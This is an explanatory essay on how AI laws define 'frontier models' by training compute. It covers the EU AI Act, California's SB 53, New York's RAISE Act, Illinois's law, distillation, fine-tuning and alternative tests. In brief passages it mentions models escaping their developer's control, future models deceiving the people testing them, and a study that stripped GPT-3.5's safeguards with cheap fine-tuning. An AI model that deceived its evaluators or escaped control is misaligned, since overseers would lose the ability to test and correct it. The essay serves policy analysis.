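Training compute, as engineers call this total, appealed to legislators partly because it used to predict ability well. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models made steadily fewer errors in predicting text as training compute increased. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, a developer can also estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A very large training run is hard to hide, unlike the design intentions that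 determine a car's SAE level, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks and produces bills and logs.

For an ordinary language model, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

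6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was almost exactly this size. A developer would have to train a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens, or make it nearly three times as large, to cross California's threshold.

### How the thresholds developed

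President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" broadly, based on dangerous abilities, but used a simpler definition until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The simpler definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government.

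According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note that the Commission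 calls this figure only an "indicative criterion", so a narrow model that transcribes speech can exceed it without being general-purpose.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went through several definitions in 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. The final version dropped that alternative and required that training also cost more than $100 million. As technology improved, the senate's version would have covered models that reached the same performance with less computing power, while the final version would have exempted models above the 10^26 threshold if they cost $100 million or less to train.

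Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on model size. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but requires far less of developers. Lawmakers had dropped the requirements for a shutdown mechanism and outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

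SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, or has begun training one that it intends to take past that figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used a different test, applying to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments adopted California's definitions and cut the maximum penalties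 by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

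### What the categories require

The American laws cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights.

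| Category | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California: frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The act's civil penalty does not apply |
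| California: large frontier developer | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York: large frontier developer | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
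| Illinois: large frontier developer | Similar, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The computing threshold determines which developers have duties, but the $500 million revenue threshold mostly determines which of them can be fined for neglecting those duties. In California, the attorney general can seek the civil penalty only from a large frontier developer. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) limits its main penalties in the same way.

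Revenue is a poor measure of which developers can build a dangerous model, though it is a reasonable measure of which can afford to write a safety framework. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In California it would have to publish the model's release date and supported languages, but not a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's original test, which Gluck describes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, would have counted the start-up as a large developer once it had spent $100 million on computing.

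A federal law may replace all three state regimes. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing it (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft keeps the 10^26 figure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would add a revenue threshold even for the lower tier and would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*, report that it would also require outside audits and allow civil penalties. Congress does not appear to have enacted it by early December 2026.

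### Sparse and distilled models

The simple formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are "sparse", meaning they use only some. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^25 if it includes all the parameters, well above the EU's threshold, but 3.3 × 10^24 if it includes only the active ones, well below it.

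The lower figure is right, because the law counts operations actually performed. But it also shows how much a developer can achieve with relatively little computing. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and the California committee's staff listed R1 among their examples of "modern frontier models" when analysing the bill. By this estimate, V3's main training run used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to meet the bill's definition, and R1's further training would not have closed that gap.

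Distillation takes even less computing power. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One had 32 billion parameters and beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. It began as an Alibaba model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so its total training computation was roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

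The RAISE Act originally covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. New York removed that clause in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording, which does not mention distillation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act partly addresses distillation by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data. But a developer that buys a rival's outputs through an ordinary subscription may not know how much computing produced them.

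Maldonado lists other ways to make a smaller model from a larger one, such as pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. These should be less of a problem in California, because SB 53 adds the computing used for later modifications to the computing used for the original model. A pruned copy of a frontier model therefore probably still counts as a frontier model. A distilled model can fall outside the definition because it need not contain any of the original's parameters.

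### Reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and it often does better if it works for longer. This uses computing power after training has finished, so it doesn't count toward any of the thresholds. Two companies could run the same model, one allowing it a few seconds per question and the other several hours, and perhaps only the second would get a dangerous answer. Lenhart and colleagues think it is unclear whether SB 53 covers this computing power, but the law's definition refers to the computing power with which a model "was trained", which seems to exclude it.

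The training that teaches a model to reason counts toward the threshold, because SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. The one-line formula works badly here, because generating the attempts also takes computing and the developer may discard most of them. A company near the threshold would have to count its chips, multiply by their speed and running time, and allow for idle time. It would also have to keep counting after release, because further training could push an existing model over the threshold.

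### Fine-tuning by another company

Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it for anyone to download. Company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so B now has a frontier model under California law.

It is less clear that anybody is a frontier developer. Company A never trained a model above the threshold. Company B did, but SB 53 defines the developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and B itself used only a fifth of that amount. A court could count A's computing power as B's, since the act counts the original training run towards the model's total. It could also read the definition literally and find that nobody has a frontier developer's duties.

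Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. In this example, A is already above the EU's line and has the systemic-risk duties. B does not have them, because its own training took 2 × 10^25 and would have had to take more than 3 × 10^25.

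The one-third rule is easy to apply when the original total is known, and it spares small companies that adapt a model to their own business. But it measures how much training the company did, not what the training changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. An equally cheap change to a frontier model could affect public safety far more than a month of extra training on legal documents.

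### How quickly the line goes out of date

A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time. Ordinary models cross it as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, while better training methods allow capable models to stay below it.

Most of the evidence on the first trend comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models. It calculates training compute from parameters and tokens where a developer has published both, or from the number of chips and the length of training. Its figures are least certain for companies that publish none of this information, because it relies on less direct evidence for them. Maldonado cites its projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

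Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached a compatible result by forecasting the total computing available for training and dividing it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in recent years. Their 90% range for the end of 2028 was 45 to 148 models above 10^26, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep putting much of their extra computing into training, but they may not. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company got better results by concentrating on later stages of training.

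Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This worry is fair for the EU, where duties apply to each model, but weaker for the states, because 200 models might come from a couple of dozen companies, and those below $500 million in revenue have to publish little. The category's omissions are a harder problem, even as it grows.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how fast training is becoming more efficient. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

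If that rate has continued, a developer could now use about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. The estimate is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end of the range and 6 × 10^23 at the fast end. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they can help someone make a weapon. But even on the slow estimate, California's threshold is now more than six times too high to catch models as capable as those it would have caught in 2023.

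Legislators could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the category small, but it would still miss efficient models below the threshold. The law would also be harder to follow, because a company would need to know how much computing power its rivals had used, including those that keep it secret.

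### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of the thresholds mostly accept these faults. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that computing power should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine a developer's obligations. A hospital screening test works similarly, since wrongly flagging some healthy people is acceptable if a better test follows. Lenhart and colleagues argue that regulators in general may do better to catch most foreseeable risks with a simple rule than to spend far more on unusual cases.

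The argument fits the EU's law fairly well. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can present evidence that it is less capable than expected for that amount of computing. The Commission can accept that evidence, so a wrong initial classification need not be final.

In the American states, a developer whose model meets the computing threshold cannot escape the category by showing that the model is harmless. A large developer must also explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do if they could, but it writes this second test itself. This arrangement is more defensible than it sounds because the main consequence of being in the category is having to publish the test and follow it, though it would be a weak basis for a ban or a licence.

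A later test examines only the models above the compute threshold, so it misses any dangerous model below it. Efficiency and distillation make this error more common. Lowering the threshold would help, as would some way to add models that fall below it.

### Testing for capabilities

The most direct alternative is to define the category by what a model can do. Biden's order did this in its broad definition, which covered large models that could, for example, substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A capability test does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, and it would treat a distilled model like any other. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop such a definition and update it regularly.

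But a company cannot run a capability test until it has a model, and by then it may already have needed to secure the model against theft. Results also vary with the tester. An expert with good tools and a month to work may find abilities that a quick test misses, and a company that wants to stay outside the category has little reason to pay for the expert. Lenhart and colleagues add that future models might deceive the people testing them. A capability test is therefore better suited to the second stage than the first.

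### Letting a regulator choose

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The AI Act's criteria include the model's size, its training data, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient model that falls outside any formula based on computing power.

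The United States has already acted against particular models without needing a general definition or a count of computing operations. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos that April. The model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself.

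Designation works well when a case is urgent and its subject is obvious. It gives companies less advance notice of what they must do, and a developer that disagrees can go to court while its model stays on sale. A regulator also has to know about a model before designating it, and a computing threshold helps by requiring the largest developers to identify themselves.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law focus less on models and more on companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. They argue that many of the dangers arise from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models internally, rather than from the properties of any one model.

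A spending test would solve several of the problems above. It would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, and a large company could not avoid its duties by splitting its work into several efficient models. Accountants can also check spending without understanding how the models work. The main weakness is that Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger company's model, unless another law applied.

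SB 53's revenue tier goes part of the way towards their proposal. But a company has the full duties only if it meets both the computing power test and the revenue test, so a company that fails either one avoids them. If meeting either test were enough, the act would cover the start-up, but also some companies with large revenues and only modest AI projects.

### Banning "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, which are meant to identify dangerous systems before they become superintelligent. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law.

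The magazine Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objected that the bill would cover systems that already exist. Supporters who want a pause may not see that as a defect. But over-inclusion matters far more in a ban than in a law like SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information. A list of traits avoids the drift of a fixed number, but it still requires deciding how much of a trait a system must have, and for a ban that decision has to be precise.

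Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. It would put fewer existing systems at risk, but it would need its own definition. AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, so legislators would have to say how much of that work a system may do before it counts as building its successor.

### Who may change the threshold

The 10^25 figure will go out of date, but the European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can change its guidelines, including the one-third rule, even more easily.

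SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing thresholds from 2027. Early versions of SB 53 would similarly have let California's attorney general issue regulations adjusting the definition of a developer covered by the bill. Legislators removed this power in September 2025. The committee's staff say this was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping the audits. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet had opposed the bill or asked for amendments.

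The staff do not explain this objection, but one likely reason is that the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, would also have chosen which companies the law covered. Leaving the definition to the legislature avoids that conflict and gives companies more certainty. However, only a new statute can then change the definition, and a bill can fail in committee without anyone voting against its definition, as SB 1106 did.

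In place of the attorney general's power, the law requires the California Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department may propose a test based on capabilities instead of computing power. New York's new office for frontier AI can ask covered companies for more information and, from 2028, recommend updates to the thresholds, but the RAISE Act does not clearly give it power to change them. The version of the Illinois bill published as the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes much the same approach, and would have the state's emergency management agency report from 2029.

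SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to value three things in a definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Training compute does well on all three, while a capability test does badly on most of them. The department must also make sure that the definition still describes frontier models, and training compute does worst on this requirement. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, but that would cover more ordinary models along with the efficient frontier models.
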